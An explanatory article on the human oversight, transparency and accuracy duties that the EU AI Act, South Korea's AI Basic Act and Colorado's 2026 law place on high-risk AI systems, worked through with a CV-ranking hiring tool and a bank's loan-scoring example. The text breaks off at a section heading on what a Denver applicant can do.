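# Human oversight, transparency and validity requirements for deployed AI systems in risk-based regulation

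## Risk-based regulation and the three duties

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) bases legal duties on the harm that a use of the technology could cause. Low-risk uses face few rules or none, while uses that could deprive someone of a job, a loan or a timely diagnosis face many. Lawmakers ban a small number of uses altogether. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes this approach and places most of its duties on high-risk systems, which the law permits but subjects to its strictest requirements because of their purpose or the product they belong to. South Korea's law has a similar category called "high-impact".

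Three of these duties concern deployed systems. The duty of human oversight requires that people be able to understand the system and overrule it. The duty of transparency requires the developer to state what the system is for and where it fails. The duty of validity and robustness requires the system to serve its purpose and continue to do so as conditions change.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Its *Recital 26* page gives the principle that the type and content of rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks. According to *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the great majority of applications face minimal rules or none, including spam filters, product suggestions and computer games.

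*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the scheme as top-down. Legislators set risk levels by judging kinds of use in the abstract, and each system takes the level of its kind, so nobody multiplies a probability by a severity for each new product. Individual systems still need some assessment, partly because the criteria are often too abstract to apply without it, and the requirements scale with a system's purpose and actual risks. Setting levels by kind of use makes classification fairly predictable for companies but also somewhat crude, since a careful hiring tool and a sloppy one start out in the same category.

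### Purpose, provider and deployer

Hiring software is an easy example to picture. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool that ranks job applicants into five stages. The software first extracts structured information from CVs and the job description. It converts this information into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. It then scores each applicant by how closely the CV matches the job description, or asks a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for a rating directly. It sorts the applicants by score to produce a shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the final decision.

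In the worked examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores candidates for recruiters is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can override it. A tool that compares a CV with vacancies and shows the ranking only to the jobseeker falls outside the category. The same matching code could therefore be high-risk in one product and nearly free of duties in another. Software that only schedules interviews is also exempt because it doesn't contribute to the choice of candidate.

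The law separates these products by intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider means the system, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, the intended purpose matters both for deciding whether a system is high-risk and for judging whether it complies. The provider writes the description, which creates an obvious loophole that the draft tries to close. A company that advertises its system for hiring cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding hiring in its terms of service. A product that its maker presents as suitable for nearly everything, with no consistent limits, also counts as intended for high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox points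 out that, under the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and therefore does not affect its classification.

The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider that sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants therefore has to show that it works for warehouse applicants, and good results on software engineers would not show this.

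The law divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority in a professional activity. In the running example, a software company is the provider and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer. Most of the obligations fall on providers, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes, while deployers must keep to the use that the provider intended. Software that only organises CVs in a searchable database is normally exempt, but an employer who reworks it to rank applicants has given it a high-risk purpose and may take on a provider's duties. The EU's high-risk duties apply to employment tools from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

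### Why no duty works alone

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its outputs, its workings or the setting create a risk. An overseer, the person assigned to this work, needs both enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. For example, a recruiter who can override a system but doesn't know when to do so cannot oversee it effectively.

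Much of that understanding has to come from the provider. Suppose the ranking tool garbles CVs laid out in two columns, and the instructions for use don't mention this. A strong applicant whose work history was garbled then gets a low score, and on screen the recruiter cannot distinguish that score from a weak applicant's. If the instructions had mentioned the fault, the recruiter could have caught these errors by reading every two-column CV directly.

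The provider of an AI system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it. Punzi and colleagues worked through an example of this problem with developers and compliance staff at a bank, using a hiring tool that contains another company's language model. They conclude that the employer using the tool may then struggle to oversee it in any meaningful way. Their argument comes from legal analysis and a simplified example, so it identifies a weak point in the supply chain but does not measure how often the problem occurs.

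Even complete instructions go out of date. If a provider accurately reports in January that the tool finds nine in ten suitable applicants, but by October it finds only six in ten, a recruiter who relies on the instructions will trust the tool too much. That recruiter is worse placed than a colleague who never read them and distrusts the tool. Transparency therefore depends on continued validity checks. These checks depend in turn on oversight, because recruiters who override the tool are often the first to notice that its performance has declined, and the provider can use records of their overrides as evidence.

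### Reading the performance figures

Statements about performance usually rely on a few numbers that are easy to misread. For a hiring tool that flags some applicants for interview, a true case is an applicant who would do the job well. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who are true cases, which is the figure a recruiter needs when looking at a flag.

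Positive predictive value depends on the applicants as well as on the tool. If p is the proportion of true cases among everybody who applies, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might screen two pools of 1,000 applicants, one in which 10% are suitable and another in which 2% are.

| | 10% suitable | 2% suitable |
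|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 100 | 20 |
| Suitable and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 900 | 980 |
| Unsuitable but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged | 180 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 15.5% |

The tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both columns, but a flag is right half the time in the 10% pool and less than one time in six in the 2% pool. A recruiter who learned to trust flags in the 10% pool will trust them far too much in the 2% pool. Instructions that give sensitivity and specificity but leave out how common true cases were in the test omit the number that matters most to a recruiter using the tool.

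A tool that gives each applicant a probability of being suitable is well calibrated if about 70% of the applicants it scores at 70% are suitable, and likewise for every other score. A tool can rank applicants perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated tool keeps the order the same but makes the probabilities wrong. Calibration also suffers when the proportion of suitable applicants changes. If the tool was well calibrated when 10% of applicants were suitable and that proportion falls to 2%, while suitable and unsuitable applicants each look on paper as they did before, an applicant scored at 50% now has about a 15.5% chance of being suitable.

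All of these measures are harder to apply in hiring. When a hospital's software misses an illness, the hospital often finds out because the patient gets worse, but an employer almost never finds out that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. The employer's records mostly show how the people it hired turned out, so it cannot calculate the tool's sensitivity without further study, such as interviewing a random sample of the applicants the tool did not flag.

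### Three kinds of distribution shift

The fall from 10% to 2% is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use. There are three kinds of distribution shift, and they cause different problems.

The inputs can change even when what makes a good employee does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, applicants might start writing their CVs with chatbots, or the employer might open an office in a country where CVs follow other conventions. The tool then has to score CVs unlike those it was trained on, and it may do so badly.

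The outcome can become more or less common. In a recession, for example, many more people apply for each vacancy, and the proportion who suit the job drops. This is called label shift. Pure label shift doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, but a drop like this one sharply reduces positive predictive value, as in the table.

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, which is called concept drift. For example, years of experience with one accounting program might predict success in a bookkeeping job until the firm replaces the program. The tool still receives the same mix of CVs and gives them the same scores, but those scores now predict success less well.

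Real changes tend to combine the three types. The recession that brings in more applicants, for example, also brings in different ones. The distinction still helps a deployer decide what to check. Changes in the inputs are visible as soon as the CVs arrive. A change in the share of applicants who are suitable affects the proportion flagged, which falls from 18% to 11.6% in the worked example, although a change in the inputs could produce the same drop. Concept drift can occur without changing either the inputs or the proportion flagged, so somebody has to compare scores with how people later performed to find it. In hiring, that evidence takes months to arrive.

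### The person who approves and the person who watches

Even with good figures and honest instructions, people may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency called automation bias. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to stay aware of this tendency. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on research into how people work with machines to divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the recruiter invites a poor candidate because the tool ranked that candidate first. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when the recruiter never opens the file of an excellent candidate ranked 140th.

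People can also rely on a system too little, often because of false alarms. A recruiter who finds that five flags in six are false alarms, as calculated above, may start ignoring flags, including the correct ones.

How much harm automation bias does depends on the person's role in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary, in which a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from monitoring by what happens if the person does nothing. A decision that needs approval does not take effect, whereas a monitored decision goes through unless the person stops it. Software that acts only after a human agrees therefore differs in kind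 from software that gives the human thirty seconds to object.

The same recruiter can be both a gate and a switch. Suppose the employer's system shows the recruiter the top 50 applicants and automatically sends everyone else a rejection two days later. The recruiter is a gate for the top 50, since none of them gets an interview unless the recruiter invites them. For the rest, the recruiter is only a switch, because they are rejected unless the recruiter intervenes, and errors of omission accumulate in this group.

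Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person who must approve every decision but does so without real judgement. The second person is part of the process and oversees nothing. They also hold that oversight is always a watching role, even when the same person does the approving. This is a proposal about how to define oversight, and the Act's wording does not obviously require it. Article 14 asks that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and a recruiter who approves each invitation can have those powers too. Baum and Laux's practical worry is harder to dismiss. A person whose approval keeps the process moving has a stake in its running smoothly, and loses some of the distance needed to doubt it.

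Their remedy, when one person must do both jobs, is to add an independent overseer further back. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody studies results across many cases and can have the system retrained. Only systemic oversight has much chance of catching distribution shift, because nobody can tell from a single CV that the proportion of suitable applicants has fallen. But a review of last month's rankings comes too late for applicants the tool has already turned away, unless the employer holds back rejections until the review is done.

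## The European Union's AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the articles as amended. Articles 12 to 15 set out how a provider must build and document a high-risk system. Article 26 covers how a deployer must use it, and Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting evidence about it after the sale. None of these articles is binding yet, because the July amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

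### How a system becomes high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. Many medical devices fall under this rule. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, policing, credit and employment. The employment entry covers systems meant to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, such as CV-ranking tools.

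Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system poses no significant risk. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, advises reading these exceptions narrowly. They do not apply to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something like a person's performance at work. Ranking applicants by their CVs fits that description well. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database.

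Under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, although Data Protection Report explains that the type of human involvement can help show that a tool only does preparatory work. The general rule makes sense because the duty of human oversight applies only to high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the category, it would also end the legal duty to oversee it.

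The draft's rule that a chatbot sold for almost any task counts as high-risk is more contentious. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads it as a presumption against broadly marketed products and warns that companies may find it hard to satisfy, since many of those selling such products mention recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing. To avoid the classification, a company has to state clearly and concretely which uses it excludes in every document, from the contract to the sales brochure.

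Without such a rule, a company could earn money from recruiters who sort CVs with its chatbot and have no duties to them under Articles 12 to 15. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for other uses that people are likely to make of a system. The European Commission repeats that distinction in its draft but, two paragraphs later, treats a high-risk use as intended partly because it is foreseeable. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether foreseeability can make a use intended.

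It is also hard to see how a company could comply once its chatbot was classed as high-risk, since it would have to declare how accurate the chatbot is at ranking applicants, marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims, among other things. Most companies would surely rather write the exclusions, which also benefit them under Article 25. When an employer becomes a provider by turning a non-high-risk chatbot into a recruitment tool, the original maker must normally hand over technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. The presumption could therefore leave some employers with a provider's duties and very little of the information needed to meet them. Article 25 also requires suppliers of AI models and components to agree in writing on what information and access a high-risk provider will get, but it is unclear how this fits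 with the exemption.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but the draft came out on 19 May. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July as the end of the public consultation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, from a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. By early December, no final version seems to have appeared of either these guidelines or the separate ones that the Commission promised on the requirements themselves. A provider can read a draft on whether its tool is high-risk, but has no Commission guidelines on how to meet Articles 12 to 15.

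### What the provider must build and disclose

Article 15 requires a system to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Suggested measures include backup systems and fail-safe plans. Article 15 doesn't mention distribution shift by name, but a tool that gets worse as the applicant pool changes is not performing consistently.

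Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. For example, a CV ranker might keep learning from the people an employer hires, while the employer mostly interviews people the tool ranked highly. If the tool undervalues applicants who took years out to raise children, few of them will be interviewed or hired, and the new data will contain almost nothing to correct the mistake. The provider of a system that continues to learn after release must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. A tool that the provider retrains once a year on its customers' records could have the same problem without learning continuously. Article 10, on training data, helps here because it requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

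Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. These must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or endanger people's health, safety or rights. The provider must also report performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". These qualifiers give providers some room to argue that they need not publish, for example, a breakdown of performance by age.

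Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
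- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These are duties to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act doesn't directly require overseers to catch any given share of errors. The entry on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still follow a bad ranking. A provider might claim to have met that entry with an on-screen warning, and a regulator would then have to rely on the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph. The Act gives no measure of effectiveness, and the European standard meant to help with this is late.

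Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that overseers and investigators have a record of what happened. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. Whoever controls the logs must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides differently. Six months is short for hiring. An employer that kept logs only that long and reviewed new staff after a year could no longer check the system's scores against their performance. A provider could reasonably recommend two years, if data protection law allows it.

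### No numerical threshold

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any high-risk use. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and levels, declares them, and must be able to defend them as appropriate to the intended purpose and the state of the art.

The main argument for this approach is that no single number would make sense. Suppose the law required 95% accuracy, meaning that a tool had to classify at least 95% of applicants correctly. In a pool where 2% of applicants are suitable, a tool that flags nobody classifies 98% of them correctly. The tool in the earlier example, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, classifies only 90% correctly. The law would ban the useful tool and allow the useless one. A sensitivity threshold would exclude the tool that flags nobody, but a tool could pass it by flagging everybody. The right balance between sensitivity and specificity also depends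 on the harm each kind of mistake does, which is different for a missed illness and a missed applicant. Any number in a statute would also soon be out of date because the field changes so quickly.

The objection is that the company choosing the standard benefits from a low one. It picks the metric, the level, the test data and the definition of a suitable applicant. For a hiring tool, it also assesses its own compliance before the sale. According to the recitals to the amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies. Two providers can declare different metrics for the same kind of tool, so an employer can't compare the tools.

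Under Article 9 of the Act, a provider must test its system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so it cannot lawfully run ten tests and report only the best result. It must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", although the provider is the first to make that judgment. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the documentation and the training and test data. If those prove insufficient, they can ask for the source code. But an authority that objects to a declared accuracy level must show that the level was inappropriate, and has little to compare it against. Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

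The objection seems stronger for metrics than for minimum levels. The Act does not require providers of hiring tools to report sensitivity, positive predictive value or the share of suitable applicants in the test. Such a rule would add little burden and would let employers compare products and decide for themselves what is good enough, whereas a legal minimum for hiring tools in general would be arbitrary.

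### What happens after the sale

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Companies also had a broader duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The July amendments now require them only to take measures to support that understanding, but did not lower the requirement for overseers.

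The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which gives the provider a lot of influence over how closely its product is monitored. An employer must check rejected applicants every quarter if the instructions call for it, but can wait for something unusual to happen if they only advise users to report unusual behaviour. Providers also have a commercial incentive to write less thorough instructions, because thorough ones make a product look like more work than its competitors.

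Deployers must pass relevant findings to the provider. If they have reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If a serious incident occurs, they must immediately notify the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches are the category most likely to matter in hiring. The provider must normally report an incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

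Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies. If it does not, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately and to tell deployers where applicable.

The provider must detect any decline in the system's performance, but only the employer knows how the people it hired have performed. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 calls for them to inform providers "where relevant". Neither clearly obliges an employer to send performance reviews to a software company, and data protection law may well prevent it. The provider's ability to detect a decline, especially one caused by concept drift, therefore depends largely on its contract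 with the employer.

Providers will have to do much of their planning for this with little official help. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, on the grounds that providers need flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty begins for hiring tools.

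People affected by a system get much less information than its deployer, for whom the instructions for use are written. A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about them, and Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation. Before using a high-risk system on its workers, an employer must also inform them and their representatives.

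Public bodies and some private deployers must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

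### Instructions for a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Ireland. To test it, the company asked experienced recruiters to interview 2,000 applicants, regardless of how the tool ranked them, and rate each one as suitable or not. The recruiters rated 200 as suitable. The tool flagged 180 of those 200 and 180 of the other 1,800. The main entries in the tool's instructions might read as follows, with all figures invented.

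| Article 13(3) | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranks applications for warehouse jobs in Ireland so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview. Do not use it for other occupations, for promotions or to reject anyone automatically. |
| Accuracy | In a test on 2,000 applicants, 10% of them suitable, the tool found 90% of suitable applicants and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged. Half of its flags were right. "Suitable" means that recruiters approved of the applicant after an interview. We have not tested whether the tool predicts performance in the job. |
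| What lowers accuracy | If only 2% of your applicants are suitable, expect about one flag in six to be right. |
| Known risks | The tool garbles CVs laid out in two columns and may score them too low. Recruiters who read only flagged applications will miss about one suitable applicant in ten. |
| Performance by group | The tool found 164 of 180 suitable applicants under 50 (91%) and 16 of 20 aged 50 or over (80%). The older group is too small for a firm estimate. |
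| Input data | CVs in English, as text files with a single column. The tool cannot read scanned pages. |
| Reading the output | Scores run from 0 to 100 and show only the order of applicants. A score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of being suitable. The screen highlights the passages that most affected the score. |
| Planned changes | We retrain the tool every January and publish new test results before you receive the update. |
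| Human oversight | The recruiter can move any applicant up or down and must give a reason. A manager can switch the ranking off and return to a list in order of arrival. |
| Maintenance | Each quarter, interview 200 randomly chosen unflagged applicants by phone. Call us if you find more than six who are suitable. |
| Logs | The tool records each score, each flag and each change by a recruiter. Keep these records for two years if data protection law allows. |

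A real document would also give the provider's contact details, the computing equipment needed and the tool's expected lifetime. The entry on age is based on only 20 older applicants, so the tool's true sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The tool could be as good for them as for everybody else, or it could miss four in ten. A provider that took its duties seriously would test the tool on more older applicants before selling it.

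Suppose a logistics company buys the tool and receives about 1,000 applications a quarter. Before using it, the company must choose a recruiter who understands these instructions and give them the authority and time to overrule the ranking. The company must tell applicants about the tool, as well as its own staff and their representatives if existing employees will apply through it. If data protection law requires an impact assessment, the company must use the instructions to prepare it. Since the company controls how CVs arrive, it should replace free-form uploads with an application form, which would remove the problem with columns. It must also turn off any automatic rejection emails linked to the ranking, because the instructions exclude that use.

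The quarterly phone calls take the most time, 50 hours for 200 calls of 15 minutes each, but they can reveal a decline in the tool's sensitivity that would otherwise go unnoticed. While the tool works as declared, it leaves 820 of 1,000 applicants unflagged. Ten of those 820 are suitable, so a sample of 200 should contain two or three. If sensitivity fell to 60%, 40 of 850 unflagged applicants would be suitable, and the sample should contain nine or ten. A sample of 50 would contain, on average, fewer than one suitable applicant before the decline and between two and three after it, a difference too small to rely on.

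Suppose the recruiter finds nine. This could mean that the tool has become worse at finding suitable people or that the pool has many more good applicants than usual. With such a pool, the tool would flag about a third of all applicants, so if it is flagging only about 15%, it has probably become worse, and the employer has to inform the provider. If most of the nine are over 50, the employer also has reason to think that the tool endangers their right to equal treatment, so it must alert the authority and stop using the tool. The provider has to investigate the causes together with the employer. If the cause is a fault in the tool, other customers probably have the same problem, and the provider must fix or withdraw the tool for them too.

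None of this would happen if the maintenance entry contained only an instruction to contact support with any concerns. That instruction would be shorter and take less work to follow, and it isn't obvious that it would break the law.

### The postponement and the systems it exempts

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The regulation did not change the substance of Articles 12 to 15.

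In the recitals, the European Union justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and other official guidance were late, and that several countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. It argues that applying the rules on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date was worth. This argument is reasonable, though limited. A company ordered to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no standard to follow and perhaps no regulator to ask, would have had to guess, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same guess differently.

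But a provider doesn't need a European standard to report the results of its own tests or keep logs, and an employer doesn't need one to train a recruiter or tell applicants about a ranking tool. Lawmakers could have started those duties in August 2026 and delayed only the ones that depend on standards. Instead they delayed nearly all the high-risk requirements together, so people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits go without these protections for another 16 months.

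Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when standards are published, and advises companies not to count on a further extension. Fixed dates make planning easier and remove any incentive for companies to want the standards delayed. They also mean the EU could face the same choice again in late 2027 if the standards still aren't ready.

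The delay matters more because of how the Act treats systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or put into service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendments moved this cut-off along with the start dates, although the Commission's draft guidelines still give the old date of 2 August 2026. Every hiring tool that reaches the market during the 16 extra months can therefore be exempt. The exemption covers operators, a term that includes deployers, so an employer using an exempt tool has no duties under Article 26 either. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not its design changes.

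Under the recitals, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off can keep selling the same model to new customers afterwards, with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company could sell its CV ranker to a single employer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in 2029. For physical products such as medical scanners, this spares manufacturers from certifying identical machines twice. It is harder to justify for software, which a provider can change for all its customers overnight.

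Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates the term with "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the change with. Retraining a CV ranker on recent applications might or might not count. A cautious provider could leave the tool unchanged to keep its exemption, even as applicants become less like the people in its training data.

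## South Korea's and Colorado's AI laws

The EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, and Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover lending. Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for a $20,000 car loan, and the bank turns her down because its scoring tool gave her a low score after counting a debt she has already paid off. Whether the bank is in Seoul or Denver affects what she can find out and whether anyone reviews her case.

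### South Korea's high-impact systems

In South Korea, an AI system is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and operates in an area the Act lists. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten areas, including energy, health care, transport, school assessment and decisions by public bodies. Another area covers evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments. The government can add areas by presidential decree.

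The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, summarises the five main duties of companies responsible for a high-impact system. These companies must have a risk management plan, be able to explain the system's results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep documents showing that it is safe and reliable. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports that they must also tell users that the service relies on AI.

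According to *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, by the compliance software company FairNow, the explanation should cover the criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, but only as far as is technically possible. The nurse needs an explanation that mentions the old debt, but a bank with a very complex model might argue that it can tell her only that her credit history counted against her. Human supervision is one item in the list of duties, which doesn't include the five abilities that Article 14 of the EU's Act requires overseers to have.

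The bank may not owe the nurse any of this. The Act applies to businesses that develop AI and to businesses that offer products or services incorporating it. The law firm Cooley warns in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) that these groups do not match the EU's providers and deployers. The company that sells the scoring tool clearly belongs to the first group. The bank might belong to the second, or it might just be a customer using the software internally. In that case, the duty to explain falls on the software company, which has no dealings with the nurse. The question was still unsettled in November, when 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported criticism from Kang Ji-won, a Seoul lawyer, that the Act leaves unclear who owes which duties. Kang also said there was too little provision for compensating people when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm.

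The government's interpretation narrows the law much further. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that in January the science ministry described high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors, although the Act's definition doesn't mention full automation. The ministry believed that no service in the country qualified. Self-driving vehicles might qualify later.

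Under the ministry's interpretation, a bank could leave the category, and avoid the duty of supervision, by having a loan officer confirm each refusal. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule this out. The Korean interpretation concentrates the duties on systems whose decisions nobody reviews, where mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected. But it treats the presence of a person as proof of supervision, and automation bias is a good reason to doubt that.

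### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in May 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the legislature moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court order blocked its enforcement on 27 April.

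By then a working group convened by the governor had designed a replacement. The legislature adopted the group's framework largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the old duties and creates new ones for technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and a few other areas.

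| Duty | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | No separate duty, but ordinary discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Deployer | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployer, every year | None |
| Information for deployers | Purpose, limits, training data, and how the developer evaluated the system | Intended and harmful uses, known limits, categories of training data, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
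| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Information after a refusal | The main reasons | The tool's role, within 30 days, and how to learn more |
| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review on appeal | If technically feasible | As far as commercially reasonable |

*Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, by the law firm Davis Polk, lists the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the old law. The remaining requirements are mostly about information. Developers and deployers must also keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

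Involving a loan officer doesn't exempt the Denver bank from the law. For the law to apply, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exception for cases in which a person reviews every output. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Under these rules, a score may count as an influence when the person making the decision has looked at it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

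### What the applicant in Denver can do

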